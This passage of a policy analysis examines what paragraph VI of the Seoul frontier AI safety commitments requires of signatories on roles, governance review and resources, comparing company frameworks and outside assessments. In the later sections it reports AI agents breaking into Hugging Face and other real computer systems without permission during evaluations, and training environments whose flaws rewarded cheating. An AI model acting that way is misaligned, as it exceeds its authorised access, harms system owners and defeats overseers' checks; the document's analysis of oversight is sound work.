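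The Code also describes an arrangement that the Commission will presume to be good enough. A board committee oversees risk. Executives who run research or product development own the risks that their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the management of those risks, and must not also run research or product development. An audit head or someone comparable provides assurance. Smaller companies may use simpler versions, for example by giving oversight to a single director. A company may organise itself differently if it can show that it has allocated the responsibilities suitably.

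The Code also defines "including", the word that readers of paragraph VI interpret differently. In the Code, it introduces a non-exhaustive list of minimum requirements. Had the Seoul Commitments adopted that definition, the items listed in paragraph VI could not be read as only examples.

### Five signatories' wordings

The signatories describe "roles" differently in their own documents, and their wordings are ordered here from vague to specific. Those for Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and G42 are as METR quoted them in December 2025. Anthropic's is from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026.

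| Signatory | Who holds the role | Can outsiders identify the holder? | Can the holder stop a release? | Is the holder independent of the product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (earlier framework) | "a leadership team" | No | Yes, by withholding approval | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, "or their delegates" | Partly | Yes | Officers probably, delegates unclear |
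| Cohere | Chief scientist, by delegation from the chief executive | Yes, by post | Yes | Probably not |
| G42 | A governance board of four named posts | Yes, by post | Not stated | Apparently, judging by the job titles |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, by post | Apparently, since the chief executive and the officer must both approve | Not required |

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* is expressly tied to the Seoul commitments, so it is a fair example of how a signatory responded to them. Under it, "a leadership team" reviewed the remaining risk and could then ask for more testing, require more mitigations or approve the release. An outsider could not tell who was on the team or whether it included the head of the product. In April 2026 Meta replaced this document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which has a section on governance and transparency. In the announcement,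 *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta promises to publish the reasons for its deployment decisions but does not identify the people who make them.

At Microsoft, the executive officers receive the assessment of a model's capabilities with a recommendation, and they or their delegates make the final decision. They must also satisfy themselves that staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do at its best, which is an unusually concrete duty. The words "or their delegates" weaken this accountability, because a delegate could be anyone, including someone under pressure to ship. However, Microsoft is the only one of the five whose quoted wording mentions both independent internal audit and board oversight, so it touches on all three lines.

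Cohere names a single post, its chief scientist, which is clearer than naming a team. The chief executive, who delegated the decision, is an obvious person for the chief scientist to answer to. But a chief scientist normally leads the research that produces the models, and so judges work that is partly their own. They probably also understand the models better than an independent officer would. Under the Code's division of jobs, the chief scientist would be an acceptable owner of the risk, as long as other people did the monitoring and assurance.

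G42's Frontier AI Governance Board consists of the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. None of these titles suggests a product role, so the board appears independent of the product teams. It reviews risk assessments, investigates reports that staff have departed from the framework, and refers serious cases to the company's Executive Leadership Committee. The wording gives the board no express power to stop a release, and the committee seems to have the final say.

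**Anthropic.** The post of Responsible Scaling Officer dates from the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. The officer now approves development and deployment decisions, oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether it has enough resources to do so, and handles reports that the company has broken the policy. The officer and the chief executive jointly make the final decision on each risk report and the plans that follow from it, then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint some of the directors. The board and the trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems make Anthropic's contribution to the risk relatively small.

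The officer also interprets the policy, and so has a large say over the standard that applies to his or her own conduct. Anthropic has partly addressed this. In the version that METR quoted, staff could report violations anonymously to the officer. Now they can choose whom to report to, and any complaint about the officer must go to at least one board member. But the policy doesn't require the officer to be independent of research, and in October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer.

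The most specific framework therefore doesn't describe the most independent oversight, and G42's apparently independent board has no stated veto. Nvidia describes separate risk teams with the authority to intervene in product launches. These teams sound both independent and powerful, but Nvidia doesn't indicate who leads them. xAI mentions "designating risk owners" but names none in the passage that METR quotes. Six signatories, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no safety framework when METR compiled its list, so outsiders had none from which to learn their roles. This evidence covers only what companies have published, and a company with a vague framework may well have clear roles in practice.

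### How little the word "roles" demands

All five wordings appear to satisfy paragraph VI's requirement on roles and responsibilities, because it requires none of the three qualities in the table's last columns. The holder of a role must presumably be identifiable inside the company, but nothing in VI requires the company to tell the public who it is. Paragraph VII calls for transparency on how signatories implement VI, but a company could meet that by describing its committees in general terms.

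There is a stronger case that the commitments require someone to have the power to stop a release. In paragraph IV, signatories commit not to deploy a model at all if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds, and a company can't keep that promise unless somebody can say no. But that person need not have a safety role. A signatory could appoint a head of frontier safety who writes advice, leave the decision to a chief executive who ignores it, and still have assigned roles.

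Independence has the least support in the text, since the Seoul drafters left out the separate roles that the UK government's guide had suggested. The word "accountability" doesn't require independence either, because in Bovens's definition the forum to which someone is accountable can be their superior, and a head of product may be the superior of everyone who works on a model's safety. A signatory could therefore make its head of product responsible for deciding whether the product is safe to release and still meet this part of paragraph VI.

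## What counts as a governance framework under continuous review

A company that assigns roles normally records them, and under paragraph VI the natural place to do so is the "internal accountability and governance frameworks" that signatories promise to develop and continuously review. The drafters didn't say whether they meant the safety framework each signatory publishes, part of it, or separate documents that may never leave the company. The answer greatly affects what outsiders can check.

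### One document or several

A ferry company posts a safety notice in the passenger cabin and keeps a crew manual on the bridge. The notice gives the location of the lifejackets and says that the captain decides whether to sail in bad weather. The manual, which the crew will follow in a storm, covers whom the captain should phone first and what she should do if the owner wants her to sail anyway. Passengers can judge the company only by the notice.

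The wording of paragraph VI suggests that "governance frameworks" are different from the published safety framework. The drafters already called the published document a "safety framework", but in paragraph VI they used a different term, in the plural and preceded by "internal". If they did mean the published document, compliance would be easy to check, because signatories without one, such as Mistral AI, would be visibly failing.

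The governance framework is more plausibly something the safety framework describes, as paragraph VIII suggests and Buhl and colleagues assume. Their view deserves some weight because they wrote for the UK's AI Security Institute, part of the government that co-announced the commitments. However, they were summarising the current thinking of companies, governments and researchers on documents they called novel and rapidly developing, not ruling on what paragraph VI means.

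The Frontier Model Forum leaves room for separate documents. In its summary table, safety frameworks "indicate" the company's internal accountability and governance frameworks, a phrase that matches the Seoul text word for word. The Forum therefore seems to treat the safety framework and the governance frameworks as separate things, which fits its allowance for recording compliance measures in other documents. It still says companies should specify their oversight mechanisms "as appropriate" and explain how they update the framework, including any trigger points and special approvals. The Forum drew partly on its members' published frameworks, so its brief is closer to a statement of what leading companies found acceptable in 2024 than to an outside standard.

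Some companies keep the substance of their governance outside the published framework. Microsoft subjects its framework to its broader corporate governance procedures, and Amazon makes its own part of a company-wide responsible AI programme. METR warns in a note that companies may have separate policies on internal governance. In such cases, an outsider sees only that a manual exists and perhaps its title. Birch, the invented company with a risk committee and quarterly reviews, might have an excellent manual or a single page, and its published framework could read the same either way.

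California has reduced this freedom for the companies its law covers. Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it institutes internal governance practices to make sure it carries out its risk processes. The Seoul text has no such requirement. Its governance frameworks are probably best understood as the arrangements themselves, wherever the company records them, and under paragraph VII the company has a duty to tell the public something about them. The arrangements need to be recorded, or nearly so, because nobody can usefully review an understanding that only a founder knows.

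### Why one test finds governance everywhere and another finds little

METR found accountability in all twelve policies because it required only a stated intention to set up internal or external oversight, and almost any passage on who approves, reports or discloses meets that test. The only other elements it found in all twelve were deployment safeguards and a policy on updates. It found capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, in only nine. The other three policies, from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, described who is accountable for the policy but did not set capability thresholds, the part that most needs someone accountable for it.

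Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined policies from the same twelve companies and were far less impressed. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, and scored each document against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Twenty of the criteria concern governance. Decision-making makes up 25% of the governance score and covers whether the company names an owner for each risk, has a management-level risk committee, sets rules for go/no-go decisions, and plans for incidents. Advice and challenge, audit, and oversight by the board or a similar body make up 20% each. Risk culture, which includes protection for staff who speak up, makes up 10%, and openness to outsiders makes up 5%.

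The internal audit criterion shows how the marking works. The researchers looked for an independent function inside the company that can review both risks and controls. They could award 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent, where 0 means no mention and 50 means a moderate treatment with important gaps. Microsoft got the highest mark, 50, for a single sentence about independent internal audit. The mark was no higher because the sentence left unclear whether the auditors examine the AI risks themselves or only whether staff followed procedure. G42 got 25 because its audits check compliance but not whether the controls work. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, got 0. Internal audit makes up half of the audit group, so Microsoft's sentence contributed 5 of the 25 points in its governance score.

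The table lists all twelve governance scores and what each company had promised about reviewing its framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025. Anthropic and Meta have since replaced their documents.

| Company | SaferAI governance score | Promise to review the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | No interval; board approves changes, with a public change log |
| G42 | 38% | Yearly external review, more frequent internal ones |
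| OpenAI | 35% | At least once a year |
| Microsoft | 25% | A discussion every six months |
| Nvidia | 23% | "Regularly" |
| Amazon | 21% | At least once a year, and after significant technological developments |
| Naver | 18% | "Continuously updated", no interval |
| xAI | 16% | No interval; intends to publish updates |
| Meta | 15% | No interval; expects to update |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | At least once a year, sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework |
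| Magic | 10% | No interval; board approves changes to its benchmark thresholds |
| Cohere | 7% | No interval; will update as best practices develop |

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the tests measure different things. METR recorded whether a passage on accountability exists, whereas Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored how much a company had specified and how firmly. A company that "may consider" a step scored lower than one that "will" take it. Google DeepMind passed METR's test with its passage on informing governments, but Stelling and colleagues found no risk owners, internal audit or executive in charge of risk management in its document.

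Their percentages look more exact than they are. Half of Naver's 18 points come from one line, which gives the final decision to the board or its risk committee. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came second on governance. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every mark so that others can check it, but that ranking still calls for some caution. The criteria come from an earlier SaferAI paper. All the marks are for documents, so a company with strong but unpublished arrangements would score badly.

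A company that matched the best mark on every governance criterion would score 75 per cent, while the median score is 20. This is the widest gap of any area in the study. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the problem is adoption, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board committees and internal auditors, whereas nobody yet has mature methods for measuring some AI risks. That seems right, but the 75 per cent combines marks from different companies, and they concede that what suits one developer may not suit another.

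Neither test shows whether a signatory complies with paragraph VI. METR's is easier to satisfy than the paragraph, because a company could pass by promising disclosure to outsiders, which is not internal accountability. SaferAI's criteria go well beyond even the strict reading of the paragraph, which doesn't require an audit function or safety drills. Cohere came last with 7 per cent, but it names the post that decides whether a product is ready, so it has assigned at least one important role.

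### Calendar, trigger and standing committee

No company reviews its governance without a break, so "continuously" can't be taken literally, but it must still exclude some practices. A company that wrote its governance framework in 2024 and never opened it again isn't reviewing it continuously on any reading, and a review every five years would be hard to defend when companies release new models several times a year. Between these extremes, signatories review their frameworks on fixed dates, after triggering events or through a permanent body, and some combine these methods.

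Five of the twelve companies in the table give a review interval. A fixed date is the easiest promise for an outsider to check, and staff can't quietly forget it. But the review may come at the wrong time. If Birch holds its quarterly reviews on 1 July and 1 October, its further training in July and its release without new tests in August both fall between them, and the October review is too late to prevent the damage caused by the gap in its procedure.

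Birch could have caught this with the right trigger. A rule that any further training reopens the question of who must approve the release would have worked in July, but a rule that a serious incident prompts a review would have worked only after the harm. Google DeepMind promises an early review if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. This covers a lot, but the company has to notice its own failing first. G42 has a more mechanical trigger. Once a model reaches one of its capability thresholds, the company must define a more advanced threshold with stronger safeguards, whether or not anyone admits a mistake.

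A standing committee comes closest to the literal meaning of continuous review, because it can take up a problem at any time. G42's governance board has the continuing job of ensuring that the company's framework is well designed and proposing updates. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that assesses risks before releases, reviews proposed changes to the company's framework, so presumably someone has to propose a change first. But outsiders can't tell whether a committee is active unless it publishes something. In Birch's case, the committee would also have needed someone to tell it about the July training run.

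Each of the three methods makes up for weaknesses in the others, and the EU Code of Practice combines two of them. Its signatories assess their framework every twelve months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to seriously doubt its adequacy or their adherence to it. Checking adherence separately is useful because staff can ignore a sound framework. The strict reading of "continuously" would probably require at least something like this combination, while a yearly review is enough under the lenient reading.

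Paragraph VI asks companies to review their governance frameworks, meaning who decides, who checks and who is accountable. But most of the promises in the table concern the safety framework as a whole, which in practice often means thresholds and tests. Google DeepMind's list of what it may change after its yearly assessment includes risk domains, capability levels, testing and mitigations, but not its decision-making bodies. If a company keeps its governance rules in a separate internal document, a yearly review of the published framework may not cover them. SaferAI's study doesn't show whether companies review these rules, since it treats continuous updating only as one possible sign of a good risk culture, a criterion worth about a thirtieth of the governance score.

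### When a review loosens the rules

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Stelling and colleagues followed two revisions made while they were assessing the frameworks, by xAI and Google DeepMind, and found that both companies had loosened some commitments without clear justification. xAI wrote in February 2025 that it "would" do various things, and in August that it "may" do them. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils with a part in governance, but its next version referred only to an "appropriate governance function". The councils may well have continued as before. Oddly, the study's summary of Google DeepMind still lists all three among the company's strengths.

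Reviewing a framework, in the ordinary sense of the word, need not make it stricter. Microsoft allows that scientific advances may remove the need for some of its requirements. But paragraph VI presents reviewing as a way of adhering to I–V, and a review that leaves the company less likely to meet those commitments is hard to describe that way. The test is the review's effect, not how strict the new text looks. If Birch replaced a nine-member committee that rarely had a quorum with one executive who could stop a release the same afternoon, it might lose marks on SaferAI's committee criterion but keep its promises better.

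In April 2025 OpenAI published a version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause, and Google DeepMind added one later that year. Under such a clause, a competitor's release triggers a review that can only loosen the safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that each company's lower standard could become the baseline for the others. In a later report that they cite, the Frontier Model Forum makes the opposing case that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

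A clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards after a rival's release is compatible with continuous review, since adopting it didn't lower any safeguards. Using the clause would count as a review if OpenAI reassessed the danger of its own model and considered what the rival's release had changed before adjusting a safeguard. If it simply matched the rival, it would be copying a decision without reviewing anything. OpenAI's leadership decides whether to accept the remaining risks, though a board committee can request information and the board can reverse the decision.

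Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors were doing. The company explained at length why it thought the change was right, and Stelling and colleagues cite this as evidence that companies can revise their frameworks openly. They say that Anthropic did not justify an earlier change. In May 2025, a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed the range of insiders that its security for such a model had to withstand.

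Anthropic reviewed its policy often in 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July, which is about as close to continuous review as a written policy gets. Some of its governance had also become stricter, since the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust both had to approve certain decisions that rely on competitors' behaviour. But it had weakened the promise to stop, which is the subject of paragraph IV. A critic of version 3.0 therefore has a weak case under "continuously reviewing" and has to argue from "adhere" instead.

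In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In response, the company announced the following month that it would rewrite its safety rules, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A serious failure is a good reason for a review, and a company that kept the same rules after one would have a hard time claiming to review them continuously. But an announcement is only a promise of a review, and the new rules may not be tighter. To judge whether they are, an outsider would need to compare the old and new texts and see a reason for each change. The EU Code requires its signatories to keep a change log of this kind.

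## How much resource would be sufficient

Paragraph VI ends with a promise to assign "sufficient resources", its only reference to quantity. Whether an amount is sufficient depends on its purpose, so to assess a signatory, one has to know what the resources are for, as well as how to measure them and who judges.

If "to do so" is read narrowly, the resources are only for the governance frameworks, and a handful of people would probably be enough at almost any signatory. If it is read broadly, the resources are for all the work in I–V, and how much would be enough becomes a serious question.

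### Three measures

The **share measure** compares what a company devotes to safety with what it devotes to everything else, in money, staff or computing power. It is simple to state, and outsiders could follow it from year to year if the company published both numbers. But it doesn't reflect how much safety work a company needs to do. Five per cent of a forty-person company is two people, and five per cent of one of ten thousand is five hundred, although both may have to test for the same severe risks. Companies can also argue about what counts as safety, since an engineer who filters dangerous material out of training data may be doing safety work, product work or both.

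Under the **task measure**, resources are sufficient if the company can finish the work in I–V before it makes the decisions that depend on that work. Under the stricter **result measure**, they are sufficient only if an extra tester, week or batch of chips would not change the conclusion.

The wording of the commitments favours the task measure. Resources are to be "sufficient ... to do so", so the standard is whether they are enough to do the tasks, which a percentage does not show. Several of the tasks are also tied to a decision. Under paragraph I, signatories assess risks before deploying a model, and under paragraph IV they proceed only if they assess that the remaining risks would stay below their thresholds. A company still halfway through its tests on release day has not made that assessment. Paragraph V was the obvious place to set a share, but signatories promise there only to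 "continually invest", with no amount.

The result measure has some support too, because the heading of Outcome 1 describes organisations that "effectively" identify, assess and manage risks. It would also catch a company that diligently completes a useless test. But nobody can know whether more testing would change the answer without doing it. Systems this complicated nearly always have something left to find, so the measure, taken literally, would forbid every release.

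The weakness of the task measure is that the company sets the tasks. Paragraph I does not list any tests, so a company that plans one afternoon of testing needs only one afternoon of staff time. The word "effectively" and the promise in paragraph V to take emerging best practice into account rule out a plan that minimal, but neither would stop a company from cutting a long list of tests by a third.

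### A shortfall of 200 person-days

Dogwood, a hypothetical company, plans to release a new model in 40 working days. Its pre-release tests require 600 person-days (a person-day is one person's work for one day), but its ten testers can provide only 400.

| Dogwood's choice | Testers | Working days | Person-days available | Person-days needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the plan | 10 | 40 | 400 | 600 |
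| Add five testers | 15 | 40 | 600 | 600 |
| Delay by 20 days | 10 | 60 | 600 | 600 |
| Add two testers and delay by 10 days | 12 | 50 | 600 | 600 |
| Cut a third of the tests | 10 | 40 | 400 | 400 |

Dogwood could close the gap by adding testers or by allowing more time, so choosing a release date is as much a resource decision as setting a hiring budget. Delaying the release is safer in practice because new testers need training. If each of the five new testers needs eight days to learn the job, Dogwood loses 40 person-days and the enlarged team needs almost three more days to finish. More testers also help little if they are all waiting for the same chips.

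Cutting tests also makes the work fit the staff available, but Dogwood learns no more about its model than it would have under the original plan. Its resources are "sufficient" only because it has reduced the work. That can be sensible if the 200 person-days would have repeated tests already run on an almost identical model, and a good team might have dropped those tests anyway. It matters whether Dogwood would have dropped the same tests with fifteen testers. The answer is easier to trust if someone wrote the list of tests before the release date was set, and if that person isn't responsible for meeting the date.

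The share measure can't detect any of this. Suppose Dogwood has 200 staff, so its testers make up 5 per cent. If it lays off 100 salespeople, the share doubles to 10 per cent, but the tests are still 200 person-days short.

Time limits do shape what real reviews cover. OpenAI asked METR to review its tests of whether attackers could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b for dangerous uses. Recommendations were in scope only if OpenAI could implement them within 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR (2025) called the scope intentionally narrow and still made 17 recommendations. Asking for actionable advice is reasonable, but a limit like this favors recommendations that fit the schedule and could have excluded an important test that needed six weeks.

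### Twenty per cent of what, and by when

OpenAI made the best-known promise of a share of computing power in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to that problem.

The team of about 25 people lasted less than a year. OpenAI had just disbanded it when Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it had never received anything close to 20 per cent. The article appeared on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul commitments were published with OpenAI as a signatory. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that executives had repeatedly refused its requests for chips, including requests for spare capacity between the quarterly budgets. OpenAI did not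 respond to his questions.

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the 20 per cent. Suppose it had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. By May 2024, the team should have had about 17 units if OpenAI had to provide 20 a year, or about 4 if it had to provide 5 a year. If OpenAI could leave most of the total to the fourth year, 1 unit might have been enough. The 20 per cent was also a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if it later held 1,000 units, the same 20 would be only 2 per cent of them. OpenAI could also have counted work done elsewhere in the company, because it had dedicated the computing power to the problem and expected "many teams to contribute" to it.

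Outsiders could check the wording of the pledge and see that the team had gone, but not how much computing power OpenAI had secured, how much the team received, or how much other teams had used for the same purpose. Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares, but they agreed on the main point. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". There seems to be good evidence that the team was short of chips, but not of how far it fell short of the pledge, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much computing power the pledge amounted to.

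The same report is more informative when resources are measured against the task. Nobody knew what solving the problem in four years would take, so the 20 per cent was not an estimate of need. But one of Kahn's sources said that a lack of computing power held up the team's more ambitious ideas, and a refused request for a specific project is much better evidence of insufficient resources than a missed percentage. The vice-president of research passed on the refusals, and the chief technology officer was among those involved in the decisions. Both also had to supply the rest of the company's work from the same pool. Kahn's sources thought that when Ilya Sutskever, the team's co-leader, left, it lost its only member with the influence to argue for its allocation.

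OpenAI had not signed the Seoul commitments during those months. Even if it had, the case under paragraph VI would have been difficult to make, because research on controlling future systems falls under paragraph V, where almost any steady spending counts as investment.

### Days in place of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time its staff and outside groups had for safety testing to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers had days for the newer model o3, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One current tester called this reckless, a remark repeated in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

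OpenAI replied that automated testing had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

This could be a complete answer to the question of time alone. If automation had cut Dogwood's 600 person-days of work to 80, its ten testers would have finished in eight working days, so eight days would have been enough even though the original 40 were not. A six-month period doesn't show how much work anyone did during it either.

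The reply answers two other claims in the report less well. One is about fine-tuning, or further training on specialised data, which testers use to find out what a determined attacker could get from a model. OpenAI had committed to tests of this kind, but the newspaper reported that it had run them only on older, less capable models. The Decoder noted that the safety report for o3-mini gave such a result for the older GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI said that no standard required fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly. If the report is right, the company left out some tests, which gains in efficiency don't explain.

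The other claim was that OpenAI had tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through development, and then released a later version. The company said the tested and released versions were nearly identical. If so, the test results still apply, but if further training had changed the model much, OpenAI would have been in nearly the same position as Birch, which tested in spring and released a different model in August.

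Outsiders could see from the safety reports which results were missing, but could not check the number of testers, the hours they worked or how closely the checkpoints matched the released models. Even people inside the company may have struggled. A former employee told the newsletter Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised". When Obsolete asked about the newspaper's report, a company spokesperson referred it to the updated safety framework.

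### Moving 150 engineers

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) is unusual because Anthropic volunteered a staffing figure. It reports that the company temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, that some researchers switched from training models to safeguards and security, and that product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

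Anthropic published this a month after disclosing that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The staff move had begun in April, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. By then, Anthropic's security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The move is easy to mistake for a response to the incidents because Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported it alongside the training pauses that followed them.

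Exit criteria suit the task measure well, because people return when the work is done and not when a quarter ends. But Anthropic did not list the criteria in its post, so outsiders can't tell whether they were strict. It also didn't give the total number of product engineers, which is needed to calculate the share reassigned, or say how many of the 150 did each of the three kinds of work. Securing unreleased model weights is part of paragraph III. Reliability and privacy are worthwhile but much less closely connected to severe risks, and some of those engineers may have done nothing that counts under paragraph VI. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out safety goals that need large company-wide efforts, at least gives outsiders some tasks to compare such numbers with.

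Anthropic acknowledged that its effort had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", which is where the incidents happened. The earliest was in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to the company from Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives, which relied on Anthropic's own account. So a model was getting into real computer systems without permission in the same month that the company began moving staff to security. Even if every team had met its criteria, the resources would have been insufficient, because nobody had included evaluations in the list of tasks.

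A less noticed part of the same post is a better example of a company closing a gap honestly. Anthropic trains its models partly in simulated tasks called reinforcement learning environments, and by spring it was producing them faster than its reviewers could check them for flaws that reward cheating, which was Dogwood's problem. In April the company froze all changes to these environments for roughly a month rather than reduce its checks. It rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for repair. Reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

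More of the same work might not have prevented the incidents. Anthropic later wrote that its auditing before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and that the most worrying behaviour remains difficult to find at that stage. It has since added new tests, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Judged by results, doubling the old tests could still have led to the same wrong conclusion, because the company lacked a test as well as the people to run it.

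### Whether a list of kinds settles the amount

The EU Code of Practice, which is voluntary but tied to binding law, is more specific about resources than paragraph VI. Under Measure 8.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories ensure that their management bodies oversee the allocation of resources to everyone responsible for severe risks. These resources must include people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power.

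Listing the kinds of resource is useful because one can't always replace another, and a company that considered only headcount would miss a lack of chips or model access. The Superalignment team had about 25 researchers but, by its members' account, too few chips. Dogwood could hire its five testers but deny them the version of the model without safety filters, which they need to see what it can really do.

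The list does not settle the amount, since one analyst with a small budget, a login and a single chip has all four kinds of resource. The amount depends on the requirement that resources be "appropriate" for the risks, which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating them. This is close to the task measure, but the purpose comes from the Code rather than from the company's schedule.

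The Code's appendix on testing gives some indication of how much is enough. Evaluation teams must get enough computing power for long runs and repeats, enough staff, and engineering help to fix bugs that would make a model look weaker than it is. They must also get enough time, and the Code gives the example of at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Testing in "days", as the Financial Times described it, would fall well short of that, although the Code came out three months later and the number is only an example. A minimum period guards against the most rushed testing but may still be too short for the work. Dogwood's original 40 days are twice the example and still a third less than its tests need.

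The Code also requires tests that are at least state of the art, so a signatory has less freedom to cut the work to fit its resources. However, companies need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate, and they may do less for a model that is no more dangerous than one already judged safe. Dogwood might have had roughly these good reasons for cutting its list.

The Code's biggest improvement on paragraph VI is in who can check the resources. For each model, signatories send the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models, a report describing the access and other resources they gave their internal evaluation teams. The public may see only a summary. Under the Seoul commitments, a company may be able to withhold its staffing and computing budgets from the public as commercially sensitive. Dogwood's home government could ask for numbers like its 400 and 600, but the company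 would be free not to answer.

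## When a signatory could be said to have broken the pledge

To accuse a signatory of breaking paragraph VI, a critic needs evidence of what the company did and an argument that the paragraph's wording rules it out. The evidence is usually internal to the company, as Dogwood's staffing numbers would be. But even with full access, some accusations would fail because the wording doesn't rule out what the company did.

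Nobody has set a figure for how many lapses a company can have and still adhere to the Seoul commitments. Doctors, by comparison, commonly count a patient as adhering to a prescription if she takes at least 80 per cent of her doses. A company that runs forty risk assessments a year and forgets one has probably still adhered to paragraph I in the ordinary sense, unless the one it forgot was for its most dangerous model. But a single release is enough to break the promise in paragraph IV not to deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds.

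### Compliance, breach and dispute

Suppose that each company below builds frontier AI.

| Verdict | Conduct | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clear compliance | Meets I–V, records who decides and who checks, reopens these arrangements every six months and after any further training, and finishes its tests before each release | Every listed measure is in place |
| Clear compliance | Does all this, then replaces its risk committee with one executive who has more time, and publishes the reasons | The preamble allows approaches to change |
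| Clear breach | Finds that a model exceeds its threshold, has no mitigation that works, and releases it | Paragraph IV |
| Clear breach | Never sets any thresholds | Paragraph II |
| Clear breach | Dismisses all its testers and releases its next model without assessing it | Paragraph I |
| Disputed | Meets I–V without a governance framework (Alder) | The listed measures may be only examples |
| Disputed | Releases a model after the chief executive overrules evaluators who think it crossed a threshold (Cedar) | Paragraph IV depends on what the company "assesses" |
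| Disputed | Cuts a third of its tests to fit the staff it has (Dogwood) | "Sufficient" has no fixed measure |

All three clear breaches violate paragraph I, II or IV, and they break VI only because it repeats the promise to keep those paragraphs. A clear breach of VI alone is hard to imagine. A company that meets I–V but never reviews its governance framework can always cite the lenient reading, under which it was free to choose other means.

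Whether Cedar broke the pledge depends on whose judgment counts as the company's. Signatories promise to go ahead "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". If the chief executive studied her evaluators' report and disagreed for reasons she could defend, Cedar arguably made an assessment, even if a bad one. If she never opened the report, Cedar made no assessment. The closing note in the commitments, that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, supports her critics a little, because a threshold barely works as one if only the chief executive can apply it.

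Real cases are harder to judge because companies word their own documents loosely. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks they studied use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant steps, including pausing development. A company that said it might pause does not break its word by continuing. Signatories that build frontier AI but have published no safety framework are easier to criticise, though not under Commitment VI, because they may have thresholds and governance frameworks that nobody outside the company has seen.

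### Six things a company may leave out

Even a company in the first row of the table could lack several safeguards that people would expect of an accountable organisation.

| Safeguard | Closest wording in the commitments | Why a company may omit it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | Outside evaluations (I); involvement of external actors (VIII) | Only "as appropriate" in I and "if at all" in VIII |
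| Board involvement | "Governance frameworks" (VI) | Executives alone can run one |
| Named person | "Assigning roles, responsibilities" (VI) | A committee can hold a role, and its members can stay anonymous |
| Deadline | "Continuously reviewing" (VI) | No time limit for a review, for correcting a failure or for telling anyone about it |
| Reporting channel for staff | Third-party reporting of issues (preamble) | Covers outsiders, and lies outside VI |
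| Sanction | A promise to explain changes of approach (preamble) | Nobody has the power to impose one |

Elm, an invented company, omits all six. Its four-page governance memo assigns release decisions to a committee of unidentified managers and testing to the research department. The committee rereads the memo often, though on no set schedule. The research department has enough people and chips. No director has seen the memo, and no outsider checks the tests. An engineer who suspects that the head of research hid a bad result can complain only to him. If Elm meets paragraphs I–V, it appears to keep paragraph VI even on the strict reading.

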